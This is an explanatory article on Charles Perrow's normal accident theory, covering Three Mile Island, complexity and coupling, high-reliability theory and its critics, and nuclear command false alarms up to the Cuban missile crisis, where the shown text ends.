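# Charles Perrow's Normal Accidents and its use in arguments about AI and nuclear command

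## Perrow's theory and the accident at Three Mile Island

Normal accident theory tries to explain why some hazardous technologies have accidents that nobody foresaw. Charles Perrow (1925–2019), an American sociologist who studied organizations, set it out in his 1984 book *Normal Accidents: Living with High-Risk Technologies*. Small things constantly go wrong in any large system, and backups usually catch them. Perrow argued that in some systems, such as nuclear power plants, two or more small failures will eventually combine in a way that defeats the backups and confuses the people in charge, and the damage will spread before anyone works out what is happening. Good training, equipment and management make such accidents rarer but in his view cannot rule them out, because the accidents arise from how the system's parts connect. Other writers have since applied the argument to nuclear weapons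 and AI.

According to IEEE Spectrum's *A Career That's No Accident*, Perrow had never thought about industrial accidents until a US government commission asked him to help investigate the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. He wrote a paper for the commission, then an article, *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981), and then *Normal Accidents*, which also covers chemical plants, aircraft, ships, dams, mines, spacecraft, weapons and gene splicing. A second edition in 1999 added an afterword on later disasters and a postscript on the Y2K computer problem.

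### What happened at Three Mile Island

The reactor heated water in a closed loop, under enough pressure to keep it from boiling. In the steam generators, that water heated a second loop, where the water boiled and the steam drove a turbine. A tank called the pressurizer, normally half water and half steam, kept the pressure in the first loop steady. A relief valve on top of the tank opened if the pressure rose too far.

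At 36 seconds past 4 a.m. on March 28, 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped. The likely cause was a leak of perhaps a cupful of water in the equipment that purified the feedwater, according to Ohio University's *Normal Accidents*, a course review of the book. The turbine shut down automatically two seconds later. With less water to carry heat away, pressure in the first loop rose and the relief valve opened, as it should have. Eight seconds into the accident, the control rods dropped into the core and stopped the chain reaction. But the fission products kept decaying, and at first they gave off about 6 percent as much heat as the reactor in operation, enough to wreck the core if nothing cooled it.

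Emergency pumps started to replace the lost feedwater. An operator checked that they were running, but closed valves blocked the water. Maintenance staff had shut the valves two days earlier for a routine test and probably never reopened them, though investigators could not confirm this. Two lights on the control panel showed that the valves were shut, but a maintenance tag covered one and the crew missed the other, so the closed valves went unnoticed for eight minutes.

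Thirteen seconds in, the pressure had dropped far enough for the relief valve to close, but it stuck open. The light on the panel showed only that the power holding the valve open had gone off, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had shut. Perrow points out that the light was itself a recent safety measure. The plant had added it after the same valve failed once before.

By now all four failures had occurred: the lost feedwater, the blocked backup, the stuck valve and the misleading light. In an encyclopedia article, *Accidents, Normal* (2001), Perrow writes that three of the four had happened before, and that the plant would easily have coped with any one of them alone. The closed valves added to the confusion, but eight minutes without emergency feedwater had no significant effect on the outcome. The stuck valve caused the damage, staying open for 142 minutes, until 6:22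 a.m. In the first 100 minutes, about 32,000 gallons of coolant escaped, over a third of what the system held.

The plant had an automatic safeguard for leaks of this kind. Two minutes into the accident, the falling pressure started two large pumps, which forced about 1,000 gallons of water a minute into the first loop. Two and a half minutes later, an operator switched one of them off and cut the other to less than 100 gallons a minute. If the crew had left the pumps running, the accident would have been minor.

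The staff had reasons for what they did. No instrument measured how much water covered the core. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* explains that such a gauge had seemed unnecessary because the vessel was always full in normal operation. The staff instead judged the water over the core by the level in the pressurizer, which was rising. Water was leaving through the top of the pressurizer, and once the water around the core began to boil, steam bubbles pushed even more water up into it. The gauge the staff relied on therefore made the reactor appear to have too much water when it was running short.

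The operators had also been trained never to let the pressurizer fill completely, or "go solid," because it then loses its cushion of steam and a shock in the pipes can break them. The main signs to the contrary were the falling pressure and a hot drain pipe below the relief valve. The crew discounted the hot pipe because the valve had been leaking for weeks and the pipe usually ran hot. About a hundred alarms had gone off in the first few minutes. A senior engineer who arrived at 4:45 said afterward that he had never seen the pressurizer so full with the pressure so low.

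Shortly after five, the main coolant pumps began to shake because they were pumping steam along with water, and the crew turned them off to prevent damage. The falling water exposed the top of the core, which overheated. The metal casing of the fuel rods reacted with steam and gave off hydrogen, which exploded inside the containment building that afternoon. Ohio University puts the pressure from the explosion at half the building's design strength. By then someone had shut a backup valve and stopped the leak. Over half the core melted, but the containment held. The NRC estimates that the two million people in the area received an average extra dose of about 1 millirem, a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray, and reports no detectable effects on health.

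The president's commission blamed the accident mostly on the operators. Perrow calls their error "retrospective" because they had to decide about the pumps before they could know what kind of leak they had, and only the outcome made the decision wrong. In September 1977, operators at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with the same make of reactor, had cut back the emergency water in much the same situation. Their reactor, running at about 9 percent of capacity, was not damaged. An engineer at the manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, then wrote a memo asking the company to warn its customers. The memo circulated internally for nineteen months, partly because some of the company's experts feared that leaving the pumps on would fill the pressurizer completely with water. The company sent out the warning after Three Mile Island. A few months later, the new instructions proved dangerous when another plant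 followed them, and the industry returned to instructions closer to the old ones.

That last detail strongly supports Perrow's case, since it suggests that no simple rule would have been safe in every plant. The memo is harder to reconcile with his argument, because somebody had described the danger in advance. People still dispute whether the accident at Three Mile Island was unforeseeable.

### Two kinds of accident

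Perrow counts an event as an accident only if the damage reaches a whole subsystem, such as the secondary cooling loop, or the system itself. If a valve breaks and the damage stops at the valve or its unit, he calls it an incident. He divides accidents into two kinds, both of which begin with something breaking. In a component failure accident, one or more parts fail and the consequences follow in an expected sequence. A system accident, his other name for a normal accident, is "the unanticipated interaction of multiple failures." The designers did not foresee this interaction, and the operators cannot understand it for some critical period.

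Perrow introduces the idea with a bad morning at home, which Psych Safety's *Normal Accidents* retells. You have a job interview, but the coffee pot cracks, you lock your car keys inside, the neighbor's car has a dead generator, and a strike has stopped the buses. Each mishap is trivial, and each had a backup. Perrow attributes the missed interview to the way the mishaps happened to be connected that morning, rather than to any one of them.

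The size of a disaster does not determine whether it is a system accident. In *Accidents, Normal* Perrow reviews the most notorious accidents since his book came out: the Bhopal gas leak, the *Challenger* shuttle, the Chernobyl reactor and the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill. He concludes that none was truly a system accident, because in every case designers, managers and workers had made large and avoidable mistakes. By his own account, the theory does not explain the disasters readers most readily associate with it.

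### Complexity and coupling

Perrow argues that two properties determine whether a system is prone to system accidents. The first, interactive complexity, is the degree to which parts can affect each other in unplanned, hidden or poorly understood ways. Its opposite is linearity, where one step leads to the next and faults show up where people expect them. His list of marks, lightly reworded, follows.

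| Complex interactions | Linear interactions |
| --- | --- |
| Parts sit close together | Parts stand apart |
| One item serves several others | Each connection has a single use |
| Subsystems interconnect | Subsystems stay separate |
| Few substitutes for people or materials | Easy substitution |
| Many feedback loops | Few feedback loops |
| Controls affect one another | Each control has one purpose |
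| Operators infer the system's state | Operators observe it directly |
| Limited understanding of the process | Extensive understanding |

Three Mile Island had several of these features, most obviously that operators had to infer the water level. Parts that nobody designed to be connected can also interact simply because they are close together. The 1999 edition of *Normal Accidents* describes a tanker, the *Dauntless Colocotronis*, that scraped a sunken wreck in the Mississippi. The wreck gashed the ship where an oil tank adjoined the pump room. Oil seeped into the pump room, thinned in the heat, flowed into the engine room, evaporated and exploded.

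A process can be sophisticated without being complex in Perrow's sense. He counts the manufacture of F-16 fighters, for example, as linear. Complexity is also a matter of degree, since most interactions in any system are planned and visible. Ohio University puts the share of linear interactions at perhaps 90 percent in the accident-prone systems and 99 percent in the others.

A system is tightly coupled when it lacks slack, delays or alternative routes, so a failure in one part quickly spreads to others. Its processes cannot wait, its steps come in a fixed order, and only one method reaches the goal. It has little to spare in supplies, equipment or staff. Buffers and substitutes must be designed in, whereas people in a loosely coupled system can often improvise them. The steam generators at Three Mile Island could boil dry in two or three minutes. Perrow gives 15 to 30 minutes for other manufacturers'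 designs, which were less tightly coupled.

The two properties are independent, so Perrow drew them as the axes of a chart and placed about two dozen kinds of organization and technology on it, using judgment rather than measurement. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled, as are chemical plants, aircraft, space missions and military early warning. A dam is tightly coupled but linear. When it fails, nothing can hold the water back, but the cause is easy to understand. A university is complex but loosely coupled. Its departments affect each other in unplanned ways, but this hardly matters because a colleague can take over a class and a dean can reverse a bad decision. An assembly line is linear and fairly loosely coupled, and a stoppage in the middle does not interact unexpectedly with a fault near the end. Perrow expects system accidents as a matter of course only in systems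 that are both complex and tightly coupled.

A system's position on the chart can change. Air traffic control became less tightly coupled when separation rules and narrow flight lanes put some distance between aircraft. However, designers often choose complexity for efficiency. A chemical plant that uses waste heat from one stage to warm another saves fuel, but one fault can then upset both stages at once.

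### What "normal" means

Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they are inherent in the system as built, even if they are rare. In the book he compares them to death: "It is normal for us to die, but we only do it once."

Perrow tried to estimate how common system accidents were. American reactor operators filed roughly 3,000 reports of safety-related events a year. According to Ohio University, he estimated that 10 percent of these were accidents in his sense and the rest incidents, and that perhaps 5 to 10 percent of the accidents were system accidents. That makes 300 accidents a year, including 15 to 30 system accidents, so system accidents accounted for at most 1 percent of the reports. These figures rest on one person's estimates, and nearly all of the events did no harm outside the plant.

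Perrow explained why few system accidents become catastrophes. A release of poison kills thousands of people only if the wind carries it to a population close by that has had no warning. He cites a US government calculation that American plants had 17 releases in 20 years with the potential of Bhopal, none of which met the other conditions. His early forecasts were gloomier. In 1981 he expected about sixteen more serious accidents or near accidents at US reactors within five years, and thought that the rarity of the worst ones allowed "another five or ten years of grace." The NRC still lists Three Mile Island as the most serious accident in the history of American commercial nuclear power. That record is consistent with a claim that accidents are inevitable, if the claim gives no rate, but it fits less well with his sense of how soon the catastrophe would come.

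### Why backups fail together

The usual engineering remedy is redundancy, meaning backup parts that take over when others fail. Its value depends on the backups failing independently. A common-mode failure is a single fault that disables several parts at once, including the backups. Three Mile Island seems to have had one, because a single maintenance test had closed the valves on both emergency feedwater lines.

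Suppose, using invented numbers, that two backup pumps each fail once in 1,000 demands. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail together once in a million demands (1/1,000 × 1/1,000). But if 5 percent of the failures are common-mode, from a shared power cable for example, that cause alone disables both pumps 50 times in a million demands (5 percent of 1/1,000). Independent failures add slightly less than one more, so the pair fails about 50 times as often as a designer who assumed independence would expect. Adding a third pump on the same cable barely changes the rate, although a calculation that assumes independence gives one failure in a billion.

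Probabilistic risk assessment estimates the chance of an accident by combining the chances of the failures that could lead to it, so it underestimates that chance if the analyst misses a cause the failures share. Perrow was thinking of the Rasmussen study of reactor safety, which had found core melts to be virtually impossible.

The arithmetic shows only that backups can be less useful than they seem, since two pumps in the example are still about twenty times better than one. Perrow's stronger claim is that safeguards can introduce new dangers, which he supports with cases. At the Fermi breeder reactor in Michigan, a regulatory committee had insisted on an extra piece of zirconium sheet as a safety device. The coolant tore the sheet loose, it blocked the flow, and part of the fuel melted. On one of the Ranger moon probes, a short circuit in a testing device drained the power supplies before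 the craft arrived. E. W. Hagen, an editor of the journal *Nuclear Safety* whom Perrow quotes, saw a general pattern in which engineers responded to common-mode failures by adding components, and the added complexity produced new common-mode failures. These cases show that a safeguard can cause an accident, but not how often this happens compared with how often safeguards prevent one.

### The dilemma of control

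Perrow doubted that any organization could manage what better equipment cannot. He thought that systems that are both complex and tightly coupled make contradictory demands on the people who run them. Tight coupling calls for central command. Events move fast, an unplanned action in one place upsets another, and only the top of the organization can see the whole system, so operators should follow set procedures immediately and without argument. Complexity calls for local discretion, because nobody can write a procedure for an interaction that nobody has imagined, and the people closest to the equipment have the best chance of working it out. A dam can be run centrally because it is tightly coupled but not complex, and a university can be run with autonomy because it is complex but loosely coupled. A nuclear plant needs central command and local discretion at the same time.

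Three Mile Island can support arguments for either centralized or decentralized control. The operators needed to rethink what the instruments meant, but they followed a rule from above against letting the pressurizer go solid. They also overrode an automatic response that would have saved the core. *Accidents, Normal* reports that risky systems tended to err toward centralization, though it grants that immediate, centralized responses had advantages. Perrow thought only a massive redesign could resolve this conflict, and that it would make the systems less efficient.

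### Abandon, restrict or tolerate

If neither equipment nor organization can remove the risk, society has to decide which technologies are worth having. Perrow weighed a technology's potential for catastrophe, from accidents of both kinds, against the cost of doing without it. He thought society should abandon technologies with high catastrophic potential and inexpensive alternatives, and he put nuclear power and nuclear weapons in this group. He would restrict a middle group, which included some marine transport and DNA research. He would tolerate and improve the rest, including chemical plants, air traffic control and mining. Chemical plants are in this last group even though they are complex and tightly coupled, so a place in the dangerous corner of the chart is not enough to condemn a technology. The verdict also depends largely on how many people an accident could kill and what the alternatives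 cost.

Perrow also considers who would die. He separates operators, users such as passengers, bystanders, and future generations, and he gives most weight to bystanders and the unborn, who neither chose the risk nor earn anything from it. A 1985 review of *Normal Accidents* in the *Columbia Journal of Environmental Law* welcomed the attention to future generations but found the economics "vague and superficial." Perrow conceded that giving up nuclear power would cause serious economic dislocation, but answered that this might be better than contaminating a populated area. That answer is a judgment about values and costs, and a reader can disagree with it while accepting everything he wrote about complexity and coupling.

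By 2001 Perrow sounded somewhat less absolute. He accepted that engineers might eventually make nuclear plants highly reliable. Besides shutting some systems down, he listed milder steps, such as making owners bear the cost of accidents and moving plants away from cities. He also wanted pools of spent fuel taken off the top of nuclear plants, because he saw no engineering reason to put them there.

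## High-reliability theory and other objections

Some organizations run complex, hazardous technology every day and hardly ever have a serious accident, which is a problem for Perrow's theory. In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, of the University of California, Berkeley, began studying how these organizations avoid accidents. Their work became high-reliability theory, the view that well-designed organizations can run hazardous technologies with almost no serious accidents. According to the theory, a good organization compensates for ordinary human failings, so its members need not be unusually careful or rational.

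### What the Berkeley group observed

The group first studied air traffic control, a California power grid and flight operations on US Navy aircraft carriers, and later added the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant. In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) accepted that Perrow's view seemed well grounded in experience, and they were looking for exceptions to it.

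The carriers were the most extreme case. A senior officer told the researchers to imagine San Francisco Airport shrunk to one short runway that rocks from side to side. Planes take off and land at the same time, crews refuel them with the engines running, and live bombs lie on a deck wet with salt water and oil. 20-year-olds do most of the work. Almost the whole crew changes every 40 months, and half the officers leave each year.

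Arresting gear stops planes landing on a carrier, and crews set its four engines by hand for each plane's weight and speed. Too heavy a setting can pull out the plane's tailhook, and too light a one can let the plane roll into the sea. By April 1987 the USS *Enterprise* had handled 250,000 landings, or about a million settings, and had no record of losing a plane to a wrong setting. Experienced crew thought the whole fleet had made six or seven serious setting errors in 20 years. Rochlin and colleagues put the rate at about one in a million.

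They credited much of this to redundancy, especially among people. As many as a dozen people around the ship listen in on the settings and react when something sounds wrong. Separate teams set the four engines in separate compartments, so only a mistake in the control tower could make all four settings wrong, and the tower has its own cross-checks. This arrangement guards against common-mode failure, which Perrow saw as the weakness of backups. A ship has no room for spare departments, so many of the crew learn jobs besides their own.

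Authority also shifts on a carrier. The Navy has a steep hierarchy, but events on the flight deck happen too fast for sailors to consult their superiors. Even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck must stop flight operations on seeing a danger, and nobody is punished for a false alarm. The units negotiate the next day's flying among themselves and go to a superior only when they cannot agree. The carriers appeared to switch between central command and local discretion as the work required, although Perrow thought that an organization could not combine the two.

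Training on the carriers never stops, and nearly everyone aboard is both teacher and student. The researchers came to think that the constant turnover helped, because newcomers kept questioning routines that a settled crew might have stopped noticing. When one carrier lost two weeks of preparation to budget cuts, they saw the risks to people and equipment rise.

Air traffic controllers, by contrast, stayed in their jobs longer and kept wide safety margins through fixed rules, such as five miles between aircraft. At Diablo Canyon, the political scientist Paul Schulman found departments continually renegotiating procedures instead of treating them as finished.

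The theory also requires leaders to put avoiding serious failures first, and to say so consistently. Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe, who study organizations, later called the state of mind involved "mindfulness," which consists of five habits: worrying about small failures, resisting simple explanations, watching operations closely, preparing to recover from surprises, and deferring to whoever knows most about the problem. An essay on their work, *High reliability organizations* (2019), illustrates the second habit with the space shuttle *Columbia*. When a piece of foam struck the shuttle at launch, managers dismissed it because they classed it with earlier debris strikes.

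### Sagan's comparison and Perrow's reply

Scott Sagan, a political scientist, set the two theories side by side in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). The table rewords his comparison.

| Question | High-reliability theory | Normal accident theory |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Can organizations prevent serious accidents? | Yes, through good design and management | Not in complex, tightly coupled systems |
| Where does safety rank? | First | Among several competing goals |
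| What does redundancy do? | Makes a reliable whole from unreliable parts | Adds complexity, hides faults and encourages risk-taking |
| Who should decide? | People close to the problem | Complexity calls for local decisions, tight coupling for central ones |
| Can a strong culture help? | Yes, it produces sound responses in the field | It needs a military discipline that a democratic society will not accept |
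| Does training prepare people? | Yes, with constant practice and simulation | Not for dangers that nobody has imagined |
| Do organizations learn from accidents? | Yes, and from near misses and simulations | Poorly, because blame distorts the reports |

Sagan then tested both theories on the history of American nuclear forces and found more support for Perrow.

Perrow replied that such effort makes accidents rarer in complex, tightly coupled systems but cannot rule them out. A record of very few accidents is consistent with his claim, so the Berkeley group's objection depends largely on whether they had studied the kind of system he meant.

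Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, argue that high-reliability research had not refuted Perrow. They attribute the safety of air traffic control to designers who divided the sky into separate sectors and left room between planes. A carrier in peacetime can delay a landing or send the plane elsewhere. La Porte and Paula Consolini themselves wrote in 1991 that such organizations work with "nearly full knowledge of the technical aspects of operations," which is close to the opposite of interactive complexity. On this reading, the safe organizations support Perrow. The carriers are harder to classify, though, since Rochlin and colleagues thought that probably no single person in the Navy knew all the tasks involved.

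The sailor's power to stop a landing also depends on the setting. Stopping is nearly always safe when the sea around the ship is empty. At a busy airport, a pilot who abandons a landing may meet a plane taking off from a crossing runway. The operators at Three Mile Island knew of no action that would be safe whatever was wrong, so even with permission to act on their own judgment, they would not have known what to do about the pumps.

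The researchers also chose organizations with good safety records. Without comparable organizations that had bad records, they could not show that the practices produced the good ones. *Organizing for Reliability*, a later book from this line of research, grants that the original studies covered subunits that did not necessarily represent the larger organizations. Flight operations, for example, are only part of what a carrier does. Dulac and colleagues add that carrier landings have a fairly high accident rate compared with many other risky activities, so the record on cable settings does not extend to the whole landing.

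Perhaps the best example for high-reliability theory is SUBSAFE, a US Navy program that protects submarines against flooding, which critics of the theory describe in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009). In 45 years, the Navy had lost no submarine in the program to hull failure. But a company under pressure to produce would find SUBSAFE harder to copy, because the program's narrow aim rarely conflicts with the Navy's other goals and no competitor can put the Navy out of business.

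### Which accidents the theory explains

Perrow blamed Bhopal, Chernobyl, *Challenger* and *Exxon Valdez* on avoidable mistakes, which leaves his theory with few major disasters to explain. In *The limits of normal accident theory* (1999), Andrew Hopkins objects that the theory covers only a very small category of accidents, defines its concepts badly and has little use for policy. Even specialists disagreed about which accidents qualified, and in 1987 Rochlin and colleagues had listed Bhopal and Chernobyl among those that met Perrow's criteria.

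The concession weakens Perrow's policy advice less, because that advice depends on how many people an accident of either kind could kill. But if avoidable mistakes caused the four disasters, the better management that high-reliability theorists recommend might have prevented them.

Hopkins (2001), in *Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?*, goes further and denies that Perrow's central case was a normal accident. He attributes it to management failures, particularly in passing on information. Several facts in the record support this view. Relief valves had stuck open nine times at plants built by Babcock & Wilcox, and the company had not told its customers. In April 1978 it received a report from an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company, who asked how operators would respond if the pressurizer level rose while the pressure fell. The same combination of readings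 misled the crew at Three Mile Island eleven months later. The company took nine months to reply to the engineer and never warned the plants. At Three Mile Island, a written procedure required staff to close the backup valve if the drain pipe got hotter than 130°F. The pipe had been well above that temperature for weeks, and the valve was still open.

Marcus and Nichols (1999), in *On the Edge*, list earlier events in Ohio and Switzerland as exact replicas of the Three Mile Island accident. That description is too strong for the Ohio plant, Davis-Besse, because it escaped damage. Perrow's defenders can also argue that warnings are easy to pick out afterward. At the time, these warnings were buried among thousands of routine safety reports, and none of the nine earlier cases of a stuck valve had led to a meltdown.

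This defense works for the stuck valves but not for the engineer's report, which described the confusing combination itself. The accident surprised the crew, but people in the industry had anticipated it. If a system accident must be one that nobody anticipated, Three Mile Island does not qualify. If the operators only need to have been unable to understand what was happening, it still qualifies, but better communication might have prevented it. Perrow could still doubt that a large industry will get every such warning to the right people in time, but that is a claim about organizations more than about equipment.

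### Measuring complexity and coupling

Perrow placed systems on his chart by judgment. He admitted in a footnote that this might be circular, since he may have called a system complex and tightly coupled partly because he knew it had accidents. He said a proper test would need more rigorous concepts, applied to systems he had not already examined.

Leveson and colleagues argue that the chart predicts badly. Nuclear weapons and aircraft are in its dangerous corner, yet when they wrote, no nuclear weapon had detonated by accident in more than 60 years, and airliners rarely crashed. Mining is lower on the chart but has always been dangerous. The comparison is not quite fair to Perrow, because he was predicting system accidents rather than deaths, and a mine can kill many people through ordinary component failures. A fairer test would count system accidents separately, which is hard when specialists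 cannot agree on whether Bhopal was one. Leveson and colleagues also point out that plants in the same industry can have very different designs, so one position on the chart cannot describe them all.

Frederick Wolf, of Pacific Lutheran University, tried to use measurement instead of judgment to compare plants within one industry. In his first report, *Operationalizing and testing normal accident theory in petrochemical plants and refineries* (2001), he noted that very few tests of the theory had appeared since 1984. Sammarco describes Wolf's method in *Operationalizing normal accident theory for safety-related computer systems* (2005). Wolf treated a refinery as a network of processing units, pipes and the points where pipes meet or staff control the flow. From these he calculated a complexity index, meant to represent the largest number of states the refinery could be in. Refineries that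 were complex and tightly coupled had more accidental releases of hazardous material, fires and explosions.

Wolf (2002), in *Normal accident theory validated*, studied a sample of 70 US refineries from 1993 to 1997 and found a statistically significant relationship (p = .01) between the resources available to a refinery and its accidental releases. The p-value applies to resources, which Wolf connects with coupling, and not to the complexity index.

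These results are the nearest thing to a direct test of the theory, and they tend to support Perrow. They do not show that the extra accidents were system accidents, since a release can come from one corroded pipe. A refinery with more units and pipes also has more places to leak, so a test has to separate complexity from size. Wolf's finding on resources also slightly supports Perrow's critics. He suggests that tight coupling may come from budget decisions, which managers can change, as well as from the process itself.

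Sammarco had 32 people operate a simulated lighting system. As the system became more complex, they found it less predictable, harder to observe and harder to use. This supports Perrow's account of why operators get confused, but the experiment did not measure accidents.

### Reliability and safety

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, thinks both camps start from the wrong idea of an accident. She distinguishes a component's reliability, which means doing what its specification requires, from a system's safety, which means avoiding unacceptable losses. Her example in *Safety-III* is a gun, which is equally reliable in an empty desert and a crowded mall but much more dangerous to fire in the mall.

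An accident can therefore happen without any part failing. NASA's Mars Polar Lander crashed although its legs, engines and software all met their specifications. When the legs unfolded during the descent, they produced stray signals, as expected. The software treated these as a landing, as required, and shut off the engines too early. The designers had missed the interaction. Perrow's definition of a system accident requires multiple failures, so it excludes this case, which otherwise looks very much like what he had in mind.

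Leveson and colleagues treat accidents as failures of control. Designers first identify the conditions that must always hold, for example that the power is off whenever the door to a high-voltage source is open. They then work out which equipment, people and rules will enforce each condition, and what information the people and equipment need. Accidents often happen when a controller's picture of the system is wrong, as at Three Mile Island, where the operators thought the reactor had too much water.

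The approach also challenges Perrow's argument that safeguards add complexity. Leveson and colleagues agree with him about redundancy, which they rank among the least effective and most expensive ways to make a system safe. As an example of common-mode failure, Dulac and colleagues cite an airliner that lost oil pressure in all three engines because mechanics had left the seals off a plug in each one. But designers can also use safeguards that can make a system simpler, such as replacing a dangerous material, separating parts that do not need to interact, or shaping connectors so that the wrong two will not fit together.

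It is less clear how much this weakens Perrow's conclusion. Dulac and colleagues concede that engineers usually cannot predict every way a complex system might go wrong, but they argue that protection does not always require prediction, since lifeboats help no matter why a ship sinks. They also agree with Perrow that simpler, looser designs are often less efficient. Whether an accident is preventable therefore depends partly on how much efficiency the owners are willing to give up.

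*Safe by design* (2020) describes another objection, from resilience engineers, who hold that a design is always incomplete and that operators make up for the gaps, usually for the better. The control approach also has its own circularity problem, because after any accident someone can name a control that was missing. To show that the approach works, engineers have to find the missing control before the accident.

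### How likely is "inevitable"?

A plant with a constant 1 percent chance of a serious accident each year has about a 39 percent chance of at least one over 50 years (1 − 0.99^50). At 0.1 percent a year, the chance is about 5 percent. Both plants will almost certainly have an accident if they run for long enough, so "inevitable" describes them equally well. But a town deciding whether to accept a plant would want to know its accident rate, which Perrow's theory does not supply. The number of plants also matters. With 100 independent plants at the lower rate, the chance of at least one accident in 50 years is over 99 percent.

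The calculation assumes that nobody learns how to make accidents less likely. If the yearly chance starts at 1 percent and falls by a tenth each year, the total chance stays below 10 percent however long the plant runs. For an accident to be inevitable, the yearly chance has to level off at some limit above zero. Perrow gave reasons to expect this, mainly that fixes bring new complications, but he did not say how low that limit is. High-reliability theorists can accept that there is a limit and argue that it is very low.

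Even decades without an accident do not show that a system is safe. A plant with a 1 percent yearly chance of an accident would still get through 50 years without one about 60 percent of the time. *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?* makes the general point that an accident-free past never rules out a later normal accident. Carrier crews can at least estimate their error rate, because they set the arresting gear 30,000 to 40,000 times in a deployment. At a rate of one serious error per million settings, the fleet should expect one every 25 to 33 deployments. Nuclear plant operators cannot collect nearly as much evidence about meltdowns.

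## Accidental nuclear war and AI in nuclear command

No state has ever started a nuclear war by accident, so nobody can estimate from experience how often one would happen. The evidence is a record of false alarms and mishaps in nuclear command and control, meaning the sensors, communications, people and procedures through which a state detects an attack and orders or withholds nuclear use. Perrow put military early warning among the complex and tightly coupled systems. Yet in the 1999 edition of *Normal Accidents* he sounds fairly calm about the American warning network. He reasoned that birds, weather and space launches set off so many alarms that "the system probably has its responses worked out quite well."

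### The false alarms of 1979 and 1980

The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) ran the warning network from inside a mountain in Colorado. *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War* (Borning, 1987) explains that satellites could see the heat of a missile's engine within seconds of launch. Radars in Alaska, Greenland and Britain could pick up the missile within 15 minutes, about halfway through its flight from the Soviet Union. Satellites and radars respond to different things, so the same event will seldom cause a false alarm in both. When an alarm looked serious, duty officers at several command posts discussed it by phone. The highest level of call would include the president, and none had ever been made when Borning wrote.

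On November 9, 1979, someone fed a test tape of a simulated attack into a NORAD computer that was connected by mistake to the live warning system. Screens in Colorado, the Pentagon and Honolulu showed a massive Soviet strike, and ten fighters took off. Perrow writes that 1,000 Minuteman missiles went on low-level alert. In *Nuclear False Warnings and the Risk of Catastrophe*, Kimball (2019) writes instead that bomber and missile forces went on full alert, and adds that the emergency command plane took off. In *Normal Accident Theory*, a blog summary of Perrow's account, iang (2004) writes that officers suspected an error after two minutes and were certain after six. Preparing a response to a submarine attack would have taken ten minutes.

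At 1:26 a.m. on June 3, 1980, screens at the Strategic Air Command in Nebraska, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, showed two missiles coming from submarines. Eighteen seconds later they showed more. Command officers phoned NORAD, whose staff had no sign of any launch. The screens cleared, then showed land-based missiles on the way, and a display at the Pentagon showed submarine missiles. About 100 B-52 crews received orders to start their engines, and an airborne command post took off in Hawaii. The duty officers conferred, and the alert ended after three minutes and 12 seconds.

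NORAD left the equipment as it was, hoping the error would recur, and three days later it did. Technicians found a faulty 46-cent chip in the machine that passed messages from NORAD to the other command posts. This machine constantly sent filler messages to confirm that the lines worked. They had the same format as an attack warning, with a zero for the number of missiles, and the chip replaced the zero with other digits. The messages carried none of the usual codes for detecting garbled data, and NORAD had no screen showing what it sent out. Perrow compares this to the valve light at Three Mile Island, which showed the command sent to the valve, not the valve's position. NORAD later changed the message format and installed monitors.

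Much of this fits Perrow's theory. The chip, the format and the missing monitor were harmless separately, and the designers had apparently not considered them together. The alert also spread much faster than anyone could explain it. But by his definitions the incident was not an accident, because it damaged nothing. The fairly loose link between warning and launch prevented harm. Officers had time to talk, and NORAD had sensor data that had not passed through the broken machine. The officers were also somewhat lucky that the chip produced random digits, because the screens in Nebraska and at the Pentagon then disagreed, which made them suspicious. Both screens depended on the broken machine, so their agreement would not have confirmed an attack, but a more consistent fault would have looked more like one.

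Borning shared the view of most reviewers that the United States was "nowhere near" launching its missiles. He worried more about a crisis, when officers would be slower to dismiss a warning and each side would be watching the other's alerts. If American bombers start their engines, Soviet commanders may see it and raise their own readiness, which then looks to the Americans like confirmation of the warning. The two countries' forces then behave like one tightly coupled system that nobody has designed or tested.

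He takes an example from the political scientist Paul Bracken. One night in November 1956, during the Suez crisis and the Hungarian uprising, US commanders in Europe heard of unidentified jets over Turkey, 100 Soviet fighters over Syria, a British bomber shot down there and a Soviet fleet leaving the Black Sea. Each report made the others more believable, but the jets were swans, the fighters were escorting Syria's president, the bomber had broken down and the fleet was on an exercise.

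### Sagan's hard test

Sagan chose American nuclear forces for *The Limits of Safety* because Perrow's theory seemed least likely to hold there. Leaders had strong reasons to put safety first, money was plentiful, and the military could isolate and drill its people in ways a power company cannot. Repeated near-accidents even under those conditions would cast serious doubt on high-reliability theory. His cases included the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the NORAD warning system and the crash of a B-52 bomber at Thule, Greenland, according to a review of the book.

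The mishaps of the Cuban missile crisis look like the bad morning at home that Perrow describes, on a far larger scale. On October 25 a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at an intruder climbing the fence, which turned out to be a bear. This set off the wrong alarm at an airfield in Wisconsin, one signaling that war might have begun. Pilots ran to their planes before an officer drove onto the runway to stop them. Nobody had thought to cancel a routine American U-2 flight to sample the air for fallout, and on October 27 the plane strayed over Siberia, where Soviet fighters went up to intercept it. The American fighters sent to escort it home carried nuclear missiles, which had replaced their ordinary ones under the crisis alert. On October 28 radar operators picked up a satellite near Cuba just as someone loaded a test tape simulating an attack. They reported a missile heading for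 Florida, and the error was discovered only when nothing exploded.

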